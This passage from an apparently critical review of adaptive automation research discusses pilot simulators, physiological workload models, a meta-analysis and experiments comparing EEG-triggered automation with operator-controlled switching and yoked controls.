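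None of the pilots noticed that the simulator was adapting to them. After the researchers explained the difference, 10 of the 15 said they preferred the adaptive version. One liked it because the next level was harder to predict, as in a real aircraft, but a random order would have the same advantage. Van Weelden and colleagues recommend that future studies include a sham condition, in which the sequence of levels looks adaptive but does not depend on the pilot's brain activity.

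Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni (2025), in *Your Eyes Controlled the Game*, compared a model's judgement with people's own. Their analysis included 51 people who played a game in which they destroyed blue and yellow cubes with pointers of the matching colour. In half of the conditions, they also had to add up five spoken numbers during each one-minute level. After each level, the software changed how quickly the cubes appeared, based either on eye, pulse and skin signals or on the player's own rating of the level as too easy, just right or too difficult. The players did not know that their ratings had any effect.

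The model's output matched the players' ratings only 36.7 per cent of the time, down from 52.3 per cent in tests on recorded data from people it had not been trained on. The players rated about 57 per cent of the levels just right, so always predicting "just right" would have been more accurate. The designers had deliberately made the model more sensitive to the two extremes, which lowered its overall accuracy. Its accuracy for individual players ranged from 6 to 59 per cent.

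Despite this, neither NASA-TLX scores nor performance adjusted for difficulty differed significantly between the two forms of control. When players also had to do the sums, they reached a harder final level under the model, with an average of 1.73 seconds between cubes compared with 1.98 when their own ratings set the difficulty. Szczepaniak and colleagues interpret this to mean that people underestimate what they can do under load, and that the model gave a more objective measure of their capacity.

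A simpler explanation is that the model was biased. Its most common error was to classify a level as too easy when the player had rated it just right. A "too easy" classification shortened the interval between cubes by 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for "just right", so these errors alone would have pushed players towards harder levels. If yoked players had received the same sequence of difficulties and coped equally well, the result would show that people can manage harder levels than they choose, but not that physiological signals are needed to find the right level.

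### What an average over 35 studies can show

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in a meta-analysis, using standard deviations to compare results measured on different scales. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and reduced workload ratings by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). Both intervals exclude zero, so the benefits are unlikely to be due to chance. If scores are normally distributed, the workload reduction means that an average person using adaptive automation would report a lower workload than about 69 per cent of people without it.

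However, the studies had to compare adaptive automation with manual work or fixed-level automation, and did not need a yoked control. Automation that came on at random times could also have beaten manual work in many of these comparisons, as in the example of the controller.

Comparisons with fixed automation are more informative if the fixed automation was always on, because the adaptive group then received less help. Extra help would not explain any advantage that group had. Johnson describes an experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman in which people working with robots reported a lower workload with adaptive help than with either constant help or none. But intermittent help might be less distracting than constant help even if its timing were random, so this result also leaves open whether basing the timing on measured workload helped.

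The meta-analysis also includes adaptable automation, so its averages do not isolate the effect of measuring workload. Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains and triggers based on performance the smallest. This fits the idea that physiological signals can trigger help before performance declines. But the studies that used different triggers also differed in their tasks and in the kind of help they offered, so the trigger may not explain the difference in gains.

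One of the main reasons for handing work back to the operator, instead of automating it permanently, is to preserve manual skill. But none of the studies measured whether operators kept their manual skills over a long period, and only two tested people without automation afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

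### Leaving the switch to the operator

If timing is what makes adaptive automation worthwhile, operators might be the best judges of it. They know what they are about to do, and an adaptable system needs no electrodes or calibration. In their second experiment, Bailey and colleagues gave half of another 40 students a button that automated the tracking for ten seconds. The rest were yoked to them and received the same ten-second periods of help without asking. The table shows the results of both experiments, each after excluding four people:

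| Average result | EEG control | Yoked to EEG | Button control | Yoked to button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel management error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| NASA-TLX score | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

The students with the button reported a workload 13 points higher than their yoked partners and managed the fuel significantly less well. Both groups received identical help, so the likely cause is the extra work of watching one's own performance and deciding when to press the button. If the students with the button did choose better moments for help than their partners got by chance, the benefit was too small to make up for that extra work.

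Workload was also significantly higher with the button than with EEG control, although performance did not differ significantly. Bailey and colleagues see this as an important advantage of the EEG system. But the people yoked to the button, who had neither a sensor nor a choice about switching, reported nearly the same workload as the people with EEG control and had the lowest tracking and fuel errors of all four groups. Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within them, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the experiments. Still, these results suggest that EEG control had an advantage over the button mainly because it spared people from deciding when to switch, which a timer could also do.

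The button was unusually demanding because each press gave only ten seconds of automation. The researchers based this limit on the average period of automation in the EEG experiment. Most people kept the automation on for about 7 per cent of the time, which would take around 19 presses in 45 minutes. A switch that stayed on until the operator turned it off would require fewer decisions, and Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods might have worked better.

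Students who used the button more also tracked less accurately and reported higher workload. People who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, so this does not show that pressing the button caused either problem.

Other experiments favour operator control. Johnson cites work by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the automation themselves. Automation triggered by poor performance sometimes made people more tired and anxious, perhaps because they experienced it as a correction. The Army aviators also understood the situation better with voluntary handoffs. Teo and colleagues are also concerned that adaptive robots may weaken people's sense that they are the ones delegating the work.

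Supporters of adaptive automation can reply, as Rouse originally argued, that confidence is little use to operators who are too busy to ask for help. The low use of the button is consistent with this argument, although people may also have preferred to do the tracking themselves. As a compromise, the system can propose a change for the operator to approve. The operator then does not have to notice the overload, but still has to consider the proposal, and Kaber and Riley found signs that this takes attention too.

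That attention matters more when tasks switch more often between the operator and the automation. The EEG system that Prinzel and colleagues tested switched about every 14 seconds, far too often for anyone to consider each change. An air traffic controller who hands six aircraft to the automation for 20 minutes makes only one decision, and may predict more accurately than any sensor-based measure whether the next 20 minutes will be hard.
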